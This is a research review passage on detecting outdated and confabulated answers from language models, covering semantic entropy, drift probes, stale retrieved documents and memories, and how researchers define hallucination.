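Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each token. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

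The method samples about ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Tuchel" and "The coach is Thomas Tuchel" count as one. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The simpler of its two versions needs only the answers themselves:

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. With invented samples, two of the questions from Elbadry and colleagues' dataset might give these results:

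| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Thomas Tuchel 9, Mauricio Pochettino 1 | 0.33 |
| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Slaven Bilić 4, Niko Kovač 2, Zlatko Dalić 2, Robert Prosinečki 1, Igor Štimac 1 | 1.47 |

The first value is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1). A detector with a threshold of 1 would flag the second question and pass the first, although "Tuchel" is also a wrong answer.

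Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across five sets of questions and six models, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

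Farquhar and colleagues did not design the method to catch errors that a model repeats. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Variation between a model's answers also doesn't show whether they are outdated. A model that has learned the names of a club's coaches but not their dates may give a different former coach each time. Its answers then have high entropy, and the wrong ones are confabulations by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, even though every name is on the timeline. Another model might answer "Bilić" ten times because it associates him with Croatian football, which gives zero entropy for an unmatched answer.

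### Errors that do not vary

Repeated errors are common enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled fifteen more answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores were almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures variation and the repeated errors were selected for having none. The more informative result is that varying errors became rarer in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but repeated errors did not.

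*HACK* similarly reports that, on questions a model is able to answer, between 9% and 43% of wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

When reasoning models are wrong, they may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning on and off, leaving each model otherwise unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and none of the questions concerned office-holders. Still, ten matching answers from a reasoning model are weaker evidence than ten matching answers without reasoning.

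In Elbadry and colleagues' measurements, outdated answers were typically somewhat less certain than correct ones, but the overlap was far too large for a user to rely on a threshold. They set an entropy threshold at the 80th percentile to catch the most uncertain answers. It missed an average of 55% of stale-recall answers, in which the model names someone who had left before its training cutoff. The share missed ranged from 37% for Llama-3.1-8B to 72% for Qwen-2.5-7B. About 31% of stale-recall answers were more certain than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if outdated answers were as certain as correct ones. These results are less extreme than the paper's description of outdated answers as perfectly self-consistent.

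### A probe for facts that have changed

The same researchers tried to detect the change directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier. The probe takes the vector that a layer of the model computes at the first meaningful token of the answer, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the total is positive for drifted facts and negative for others.

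They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, keeping all questions about the same fact in the same set. They also restricted the main test to years after the model's cutoff, because a question about 2012 can't concern a change after the cutoff, so the year alone would reveal the label. With all years included, the probe scored 0.94–0.98. The second-last column below shows the restricted results, and the last column shows results for a separate probe that distinguishes stale-recall answers from unmatched ones.

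| Model | Cutoff | Drift probe | Outdated or unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 0.914 | 0.965 ± 0.027 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 0.925 | 0.990 ± 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 0.923 | 0.987 ± 0.017 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 0.827 | 0.889 ± 0.111 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 0.801 | 0.939 ± 0.070 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 0.828 | 0.995 ± 0.009 |

Eleven existing measures of confidence, consistency or correctness averaged only 0.49–0.56 at detecting drifted facts. Semantic entropy scored 0.54.

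This comparison is weaker evidence against those measures than it looks, because they are designed to find wrong answers and the models were usually wrong about unchanged facts too. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions about drifted facts wrong, and 85 of 100 about unchanged ones. A perfect error detector would flag all 180 errors and nothing else, but its AUROC for separating drifted facts from unchanged ones would be only 0.55. Elbadry and colleagues say that the table does not rank the methods.

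The drift probe is not meant to respond to an old name when the fact has not changed since the cutoff. On every model, it gave such answers negative scores on average, while stale-recall answers averaged above zero. This is good evidence that the probe does more than recognise the names of former holders. It also means that the probe would miss many avoidable errors, such as naming a coach who was replaced a year before the cutoff.

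### What the probe may be reading

Since the training text can't cover later handovers, the probe must rely on things that make a change likely, and one obvious candidate is how often the post has changed hands before. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a baseline that uses nothing from inside the model:

score = 1 − e^(−*ρt*)

In this formula, *ρ* is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and *t* is the number of years from the cutoff to the date in the question. A club that changed coach six times in twelve years has a *ρ* of 0.5, so two years after the cutoff its score is 0.63. A company that changed owner once in those twelve years scores 0.15 two years after the cutoff.

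On the 92% of questions about posts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff, this baseline reached 0.709, better than any of the confidence measures, and the probe reached 0.905. On the other 8%, the baseline got exactly 0.5 because it gives every question the same score. The probe got 0.777 on those questions.

The probe therefore detects more than past turnover, but a better baseline might perform nearly as well. The current baseline doesn't include how long the present holder has served or when the term is due to end. For example, Llama-2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Text from before the model's cutoff was enough to predict that he would leave, because he was then in the last months of his second term and the state does not allow a third in a row.

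The year in a question may also still help the probe. If a club changed coach in early 2025, the labelling rule marks a question about 2024 as unchanged for Llama-2 and one about 2026 as drifted. A later year is therefore still a hint that the answer has drifted, especially for models with early cutoffs, which are the ones on which the probe did best. But removing temporal markers from the prompts lowered the probe's average score only from 0.919 to 0.881, which suggests that such cues are not the main source of the signal. The paper does not specify whether the markers included the year itself.

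A further test used facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, so they had drifted for one model but not the other. With identical prompts, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of cases. Fixed properties of the question, such as a club's fame, can't produce that difference. However, each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels. Some comparisons also used as many as 985 questions, which is more questions than a fifth of the facts could plausibly supply. Unless the researchers retrained the probes in rotation, those comparisons probably included facts the probes had been trained on.

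The signal is weaker for new relations and for facts mentioned less often. A probe trained on the four original relations scored 0.785 on fourteen new ones. It scored 0.945 on the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in Dolma, an open text collection, and 0.782 on the quarter with the fewest.

### Old names and invented names

The separate probe comes closest to showing whether an outdated name can be distinguished from an invented one. Its scores are very high (0.89 to 0.99), but several things could inflate them.

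One possible confound is the model's familiarity with the subject. In the published examples, the outdated answer is about Paris Saint-Germain and the unmatched one is about NK Lokomotiva. If models mostly give real former holders for famous subjects and unmatched names for obscure ones, a probe could separate the two by detecting how much the model has learned about the subject, rather than where the name came from.

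Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, make this explanation more plausible. They sorted wrong answers by how strongly they depended on the subject named in the question, which they measured by blocking the model's attention to the subject and checking how much the output changed. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an example of an error with strong dependence, since Obama is strongly associated with Chicago. On a Llama model, detectors scored only 0.48–0.69 at separating such errors from correct answers, but 0.86–0.93 for errors with little dependence on the subject. Errors with little dependence made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34% about the most popular.

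Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. A former coach's name is probably recalled too, so the separate probe may detect recall in general. It would still help find invented names, but it might classify a name recalled from the wrong club, such as Bilić from Lokomotiv Moscow, as outdated, and a lucky guess at a former coach as invented. Comparing outdated and unmatched answers about equally well-known clubs would test this.

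Some groups are also very small. Qwen-2.5-7B gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the whole dataset, so the held-out fifth would contain about four, which helps explain the interval of ±0.111. The probe was also not trained or tested on obsolete-current answers, which name whoever held the post at the cutoff.

Finally, the probe had an easier task than it would have in use, because it was given only wrong answers about drifted facts. A working system would first have to filter out correct answers and answers about unchanged facts, and Elbadry and colleagues do not report how well the probes perform in sequence.

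### Choosing which answers to check

An imperfect detector can still be useful if it directs a limited number of searches to the questions that need them. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by ranking each model's test questions and checking only the top 20% against Wikidata.

| Method of ranking | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
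| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The drift probe did best, but counting past changes did surprisingly well for a method that needs no access to the model. First-token entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about how to begin its answer, also found more than twice as many outdated answers as chance would, even though its AUROC for drifted facts in general was only 0.53, close to chance. For posts with no earlier recorded change, the probe's lead over first-token entropy shrank to four points, 48% against 44%.

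The simulation automatically gave every checked question the right answer, so a real search engine would do worse. Its accuracy was 71.7% when a random fifth of the questions were checked, which implies about 65% without any checks. But the counts of right answers in the dataset allow an average of at most about 45%, even on generous assumptions, so "accuracy" must include something besides naming the right holder, perhaps every answer about an unchanged fact.

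A second simulation, on four models, counted only answers that named someone on the timeline. With 20% of questions checked, the drift probe found 66% of the outdated answers, and the best of nine other methods found 34%. This restriction excludes the unmatched answers that complicate the other tests. However, a system in use would need a timeline to exclude them, and anyone with an up-to-date timeline could look up the right name.

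None of the six models has more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the probes would work on the large models of late 2026.

### A detector that failed

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* also reports a linear probe, with a very different result. Hossain and colleagues trained it to detect conflicts, cases where a model favours the earlier holder until the question includes a date. On new subjects, the probe scored between 0.47 and 0.66. At the main threshold, it detected 3–23% of the conflicts.

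The two results are compatible because the probes predicted different things. The subject alone partly indicates how likely a fact is to have drifted. In the conflict benchmark, every record is a handover, so past turnover helps much less. There, the probe had to predict how the model ranks two particular names, which are often nearly tied, and whether a date would reverse the order.

Conflicts were also rare, at 2–7% of the records. Qwen-2.5-1.5B had 123 conflicts in the training data and 32 in the test data. An earlier version of the test let the same subject appear in both sets, and its scores were higher, at 0.60–0.69. Elbadry and colleagues kept the facts in their training and test data separate from the start, so this fault does not explain their better result.

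A developer can therefore use a drift probe only to find facts that may need checking, not to predict which outdated answers a date in the prompt would correct.

### Without access to the model's internals

Most chatbot users can't read a model's internal vectors, but they can ask it whether the answer to a question is likely to change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models this about questions that people had sent to a chat assistant. The models' average F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.37 to 0.88, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. Random guessing gets 0.64. The models' uncertainty about their answers correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether the answers change. The study also found that changeability was a better predictor of when GPT-4o searched the web than any uncertainty measure was.

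The answer to nearly any question about a current office-holder could change. Knowing this helps identify questions worth looking up, but it doesn't show whether the name given is wrong.

Asking a model to rate its confidence may detect wrong answers better than asking the question again. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.92 for a DeepSeek model's own ratings and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet's on trivia questions, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. The figures are rough because there were so few errors, and the test did not examine outdated names separately.

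Another option is to compare the model's answers with a second model's. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen-2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made the same error every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise finds that disagreement between models exposes some wrong answers that one model gives consistently.

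A second model can miss an outdated name if both models' training text ends before the handover, because both can name the former holder. A model with a later cutoff is a better check, and a source that shows its date, such as the organisation's own website, is better still.

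## Wrong holders supplied by retrieved documents and stored memories

Looking up a name corrects an outdated answer only if the text found is current. A retrieval system searches the web or a document collection and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt. Agent memory does the same with notes that the system saved during earlier conversations or tasks. Either can supply a former holder's name, and the model may repeat it even if it learned the right name in training.

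The answer alone doesn't show where the wrong name came from. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot's outdated answer about NATO matched the article it cited, but ChatGPT's outdated answer about the pope contradicted its source. Gizmodo reported a third case, in which Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A matching citation makes the document the more likely source, but the model could have learned the same outdated fact in training.

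### Right answers lost to an outdated document

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model give up an answer that it gets right unaided. Their 317 questions concern advice and rules that have since changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. None asks for an office-holder, but the current rule corresponds to the holder and the old rule to its predecessor. The main measure is:

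share overturned = right answers lost with the outdated document / right answers without a document

The researchers mention a legal reversal that illustrates this. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required American courts to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Court ended this rule in June 2024. Suppose a model correctly answers that courts no longer have to defer. The researchers then ask again, adding a line of text from 2015 that recommends deference. If the model now answers that courts must defer, the document has made it abandon a right answer. The question doesn't count if the model gave the old rule before it was shown the document.

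| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
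| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

For the four open models, these rates come from a prompt that labels the old text "most current" and tells the model to follow it over prior knowledge, so they partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. With a neutral label and no such instruction, Qwen2.5-7B lost 36% of its right medical answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost 30%. In the other three fields, the neutral rates were 29–44% for Qwen and 15–17% for Llama. These lower figures are a better guide to ordinary retrieval, though each "document" was still a single line instead of a full page with clues to its age.

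The measure also counts unclear answers as lost, so not every loss is a switch to the old rule. When the researchers instead supplied a current document for each medical question, none of the six open models they tested lost a right answer, so added text alone did not cause the losses.

### The same document before and after it expires

An old document can still support the right answer, as the 2015 text on *Chevron* would for a question about 2020. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also tested whether models rely on a document less once it no longer applies. For 50 reversals with a known end date, they kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering.

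applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

For *Chevron*, the model should answer that courts must defer in 2020 but need not in 2025. Its gap is 1 if it does this for every item, and 0 if it follows the document on both dates for every item.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
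| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question, the larger Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one on 6 of the 50 items. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, the model switched on all 50. The second task is much easier because the model only has to compare two dates, while the first requires it to know that the rule changed. Web pages rarely state when their information stops applying. An article from early 2026 that names Keir Starmer as prime minister has a publication date, but it can't contain the date he left office.

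A low gap doesn't by itself show that a model relies on old documents. A model that gave the new answer on both dates would also have a gap of 0, but its answer about the present would be right.

Recognising that a document is old may not be enough either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When other prompts gave it the same outdated documents and told it to follow them, 35 of its 53 right answers still became wrong.

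### Old and new text side by side

Searches usually return several pages, and a memory may contain both an old fact and its correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements. They told the model in the prompt that a higher-numbered statement replaces any earlier one that contradicts it.

Each of 74 questions had two sets of four statements. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both sets therefore contained the right answer and were about equally long.

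Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly when the newest statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the outdated statement was present, Qwen2.5-7B changed 41 answers (55%) to the older value and Qwen3-14B changed nine (12%). The scoring was slightly generous, since Qwen2.5-7B once gave both Harare and Paris as the capital of France and was marked correct because its answer included Harare, the newer value.

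The newer facts were invented, while the older ones were mostly true. The older statement about Microsoft's chief executive named Satya Nadella, and the newer one named Steve Jobs. When Qwen2.5-7B answered "Satya Nadella", it was therefore repeating a name that it had seen in the outdated memory and had probably also learned in training. Training alone did not produce the error, because the model answered "Steve Jobs" when the Nadella statement was absent. But an outdated statement with an unfamiliar name might have misled the model less. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the facts to separate the effect of the outdated memory from that of training.

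In an earlier experiment, a search program selected statements from a history of 455. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the program retrieved the newest statement every time.

Results with real documents are mixed. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used current and old versions of Wikipedia articles, with their dates, and told models to prefer the most recent information. Outdated passages still lowered scores by at least 20% even when the search had also found the current passage. A right answer scores 1, an expression of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, so replacing a right answer with an outdated one lowers the score by two points.

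Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found a smaller effect with newer models. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 questions correctly when given only the pages needed for the answer, and 64.6% when outdated pages were added. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when pages about a slightly different question were also added. One question was about who has the most Album of the Year wins. An outdated page showed Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied with four, while a newer page named Taylor Swift, who leads only among artists.

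These results are compatible with the much larger losses in the medical questions, because GPT-5.4-mini had the current page as well as the old ones and could compare their dates, whereas the models in the medical test had only the outdated text. Hu and colleagues also swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing their content, and accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. Models therefore use dates to choose between pages, which makes them vulnerable to wrong dates.

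### Documents from after the question time

Preferring the newest document is reasonable for questions about the present, but it can produce a successor error when the question is about the past. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models who held a position at a past date while showing them a paragraph about the current holder. For example, they asked for the American president on 11 July 2007 and supplied text about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. They also tested the reverse, asking about the end of 2024 while showing a paragraph about a former holder.

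Across five models, the older paragraphs lowered accuracy by an average of about 10 percentage points and the later ones by 25, which the paper reports as relative declines of 18% and 48%. The later paragraphs may have lowered accuracy more partly because they always named the current holder, who is often better known than a former holder chosen at random.

The next table covers the questions about past dates. Its last two columns show how often the model wrongly named the current holder.

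| Model | Right, no paragraph | Right, later paragraph | Current holder, no paragraph | Current holder, later paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 57.3% | 0.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 26.6% | 2.6% | 64.2% |
| Phi-4 | 47.8% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 77.9% |

Phi-4 rarely named the current holder without the paragraph but did so in more than three quarters of its answers with it, so the paragraph clearly supplied most of those names. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by six points with the paragraph, but it named the current holder hardly more often than before. Most of its additional errors were names that were never on the timeline, so a document can cause a wrong answer without supplying the name.

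GPT-4o wrote these paragraphs, and each was closely related to its question. When Zhu and colleagues used passages retrieved from Wikipedia instead, temporally shifted answers of all kinds rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points, compared with up to 60 for the GPT-4o paragraphs. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 13 points. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the search, which often returned irrelevant passages. Models can recognise these more easily than closely related text from the wrong time.

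Storing dates with each memory should make it easier to match a holder to the right period, but it does not prevent every mismatch. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps contradictory facts and attaches start and end dates to them where possible. The researchers examined 100 of its errors on Complex-TR, a test about people's careers and other dated facts, and found that in 42 the system had retrieved the right entities but matched them to the wrong time span. The system answered about 90% of the test's questions correctly, so these mismatches make up roughly 4% of all its answers.

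The 42% can't serve as a count of predecessor and successor errors, because not all of those 42 errors are temporally shifted answers, and a clearer successor error appears in another category. In the published example from the 42, the question was where Ott-Heinrich Keller worked between August 1941 and March 1945. The system named the Naval Academy at Mürwik but left out the University of Münster, so its answer was incomplete but not wrong about the period. The other category covers 18 errors such as confusing "before" with "after". Asked where Karyn Temple worked after the Recording Industry Association of America, the system skipped the Department of Justice and named a later employer, the Copyright Office.

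### Finding out where a name came from

A researcher can identify the source of a wrong name by asking the model the same question without documents, with a current document and with an outdated one. For example, the question might be who was British prime minister in December 2026. The right answer is Andy Burnham, and the outdated document names Keir Starmer.

| No document | Current document | Outdated document | Likely source of "Starmer" |
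|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Burnham | Starmer | The outdated document |
| Starmer | Burnham | Starmer | Training when there is no document; unclear when there is an outdated one |
| Starmer | Starmer | Starmer | Training, which even the current document did not override |

The second row is ambiguous because the old name is in both the model's training data and the document. Using a document from 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister, would help show which source the model is using. If the answer changed to "Sunak", the model would be following the document. The question's wording and date have to stay the same, since changing them can also change the answer. Repeating each version several times would show whether a difference is larger than the model's usual variation.

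Hu and colleagues applied a similar method to real searches. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer, they asked the question again with only the pages needed to answer it correctly, then with the other search results added back. In the most common type of failure, the model answered correctly from the needed pages alone and incorrectly once the others were added. This shows that the other pages caused the error, but not that they were outdated, since some were misleading in other ways.

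Retrieval still corrects many errors. In the same study, web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. In Ahmed and colleagues' medical test, giving the open models a current document corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without it.

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how much the model already knows and how often the search returns outdated documents. Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document and all 87 with a current one. With an outdated document, it kept only 6 of its 64 right answers. Assuming it got the other 23 questions wrong with outdated documents, retrieval would lower its accuracy once more than about 28% of the documents were outdated. GPT-5.5 answered 83 correctly without a document, so current documents could correct at most four answers, while with outdated ones it got 74 of those 83 wrong. The same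 calculation gives a limit of about 5%.

These limits apply to one set of questions and, for Llama, a prompt that told the model to follow the document. They would be much higher for facts that changed after the training cutoff, because the model would answer few of those questions correctly without a document. Even then, an outdated document can be worse than none. Ouyang and colleagues found that models often answered "Unknown" when the search found nothing relevant, but gave confident wrong answers when it found only outdated text.

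## Whether a temporally shifted answer is a hallucination

Researchers who study the same wrong answers disagree about whether to call them hallucinations. Wallat and colleagues used the phrase "temporal hallucinations" to sum up an error analysis in which some answers named a predecessor or successor. Atri and colleagues, who measured drift towards present-day answers in ChronoScope, wrote that "these errors are not hallucinations". Elbadry and colleagues take neither side, but separate outdated answers from fabricated ones because the two have different origins.

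All three groups mark the answers wrong, so the dispute is partly about what to call them. But the name affects which errors researchers count.

### Arguments for the label

Wallat and colleagues neither define hallucination nor argue for using the term. The case for calling a temporally shifted answer a hallucination is that the answer is false, the model states it fluently and confidently, and it misleads the user as much as an invented answer would.

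The first premise looks hard to deny. When T5 named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, its answer amounted to "May was prime minister in 2011", which is false. Atri and colleagues would reply that the answer is factually correct but attached to the wrong time, since May did later become prime minister. However, almost any wrong answer is right for some other question. "Paris" is the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Italy?", and few people would call it factually correct just because Paris is the capital of France.

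There is some reason to treat time differently from place, because training text usually gives the country but seldom the year. That omission helps explain the error, but the answer for 2011 is still false.

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response doesn't openly express doubt, so the reader has no cue to check it. One objection is that a 2022 almanac also lists Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania without any sign of doubt, and nobody would say the almanac is hallucinating when someone reads it in 2024. The comparison works for the question "Who is the governor?" but less well for Llama-2-7B, which named Wolf in answer to a question about 2024, because the almanac doesn't cover that year.

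An outdated name can mislead a user, and it may be even harder to catch than an invented one. Someone who searches for Wolf will find years of pages that call him governor, while a search for a made-up governor should find nothing. Harm measures how serious an error is, though, and doesn't determine what kind of error it is. An arithmetic mistake can do as much damage as an invented court case and have a different cause.

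### Arguments against it

The case against calling a temporally shifted answer a hallucination also has three premises: the content comes from the training data, the error is systematic, and it may need a different remedy.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument from sources. It defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names the Tokyo Games, although Paris hosted in 2024. The answer is wrong but matches the training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination.

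Under their definition, a true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document in the prompt says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars, and the user asks where the Games were held according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

Other researchers keep the label even when the content has a source. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, first identify false statements and then sort them by what the training data contained:

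- **Type A:** the correct fact was there.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was there, or the model took a fact out of context.
- **Type C:** neither a correct nor an incorrect fact was there.

HALoGEN calls all three of its error types hallucinations, even when the error comes from the training data. For example, many of the non-existent software packages that models tried to import appeared under the same names in the training data. A temporally shifted answer could be type B, because the model has taken a true fact out of its period. It could equally be type A if the training data also contained the right answer.

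The argument from sources is also stronger for some temporally shifted answers than for others. Training text from before September 2022 supports "Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania". News from 2010 to 2018 supports "May is prime minister", but it contradicts the claim that she was prime minister in 2011, when David Cameron held the office. May's name therefore has a source only if the year is not part of the claim.

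ChronoScope's drift fits the premise that the error is systematic, since its wrong answers share a direction. But invented answers can follow patterns too. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes a range of GPT-3.5's errors to one part of a prompt overshadowing another. In one example, a request for rock musicians from Korea produced a list that included a well-known ballad singer, Shin Seung-hun. The paper calls these errors hallucinations even though they have a regular cause. And not all temporally shifted answers are systematic, since a model that hasn't learned the dates may name a different former coach each time.

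The argument from remedies has some practical force. Bang and colleagues point out that declining to answer prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can supply missing facts. For drift, Atri and colleagues suggest explicitly tracking the period under discussion, rewarding models in training for staying within it, and making retrieval sensitive to dates.

Still, errors that need different remedies can share a name. Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" both for errors that rewording can correct and for errors that probably require new information. Temporally shifted answers divide in much the same way. Llama-2-7B needed new information to name Wolf's successor, while a recoverable answer needs only a date in the prompt. If needing a different remedy ruled out the label "hallucination", it would also be a reason to stop treating temporally shifted answers as a single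 group.

Elbadry and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't claim that outdated answers aren't hallucinations. Their premises are that a former holder's name reflects knowledge that was once valid, that a fabricated name does not, and that existing detectors generally flag both without distinguishing them. But a name's place on the timeline doesn't show how the model arrived at it, since the model may have guessed a name that matches a holder, and a name that matches no holder isn't necessarily invented.

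### Falsity, source and arbitrariness

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers sometimes use "hallucination" and "factuality" interchangeably, although the concepts differ.

The broadest definitions require only that a statement be false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, such as a database or a document. The reference should have a fixed version, and the evaluator must decide which source prevails when two conflict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, similarly describe hallucinations as "plausible yet incorrect statements".

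Several works that define hallucination by falsity explicitly count outdated answers as hallucinations. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) has a category called "outdatedness hallucination" and illustrates it with a model that names Donald Trump as president after Joe Biden has taken office. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the same category, and *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) names outdated knowledge as a cause of "factuality hallucinations".

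Bang and colleagues' definition depends on the source instead. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) mixes the two approaches. It describes factual hallucinations as incorrect information, but its formula requires that no fact in the training data support the statement. A correct guess without such support would satisfy the formula but not the description.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing causes hallucinations, but their definition of hallucination would still cover a false statement that a model repeats every time.

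Four cases show how much depends on the definition:

- **A change after the cutoff.** Llama-2-7B names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024.
- **A successor for a past year.** T5 names Theresa May for 2011.
- **A neighbour named by a lucky guess.** A model that has learned nothing about NK Lokomotiva's coaches picks a Croatian coach at random for 2018. It happens to choose Mario Tokić, who left in December 2017.
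- **An invented name.** The same model makes up a coach who doesn't exist.

| Answer | False? | No source in the training data? | Arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf for 2024 | Yes | No, if the source need only show that he was governor | No, if the model repeats it |
| May for 2011 | Yes | No for "May was prime minister"; yes for "in 2011" | No, if the model repeats it |
| Tokić for 2018, as a guess | Yes | Depends on whether the training text mentioned his time at the club | Yes |
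| Invented coach | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Testing only whether the answer is false gives the same result in all four cases. Kim and colleagues propose also requiring confidence, which changes the result only for answers that express doubt.

The lucky guess is the hardest case for a definition based on sources. If the training data included an article about Tokić's time at Lokomotiva, his name has a source, even though the model learned nothing from the article and chose him by chance. Elbadry and colleagues' program would also match the guess to a former holder. Repeating the question might reveal that the model was guessing, but it would not reveal an invented name that the model gives every time.

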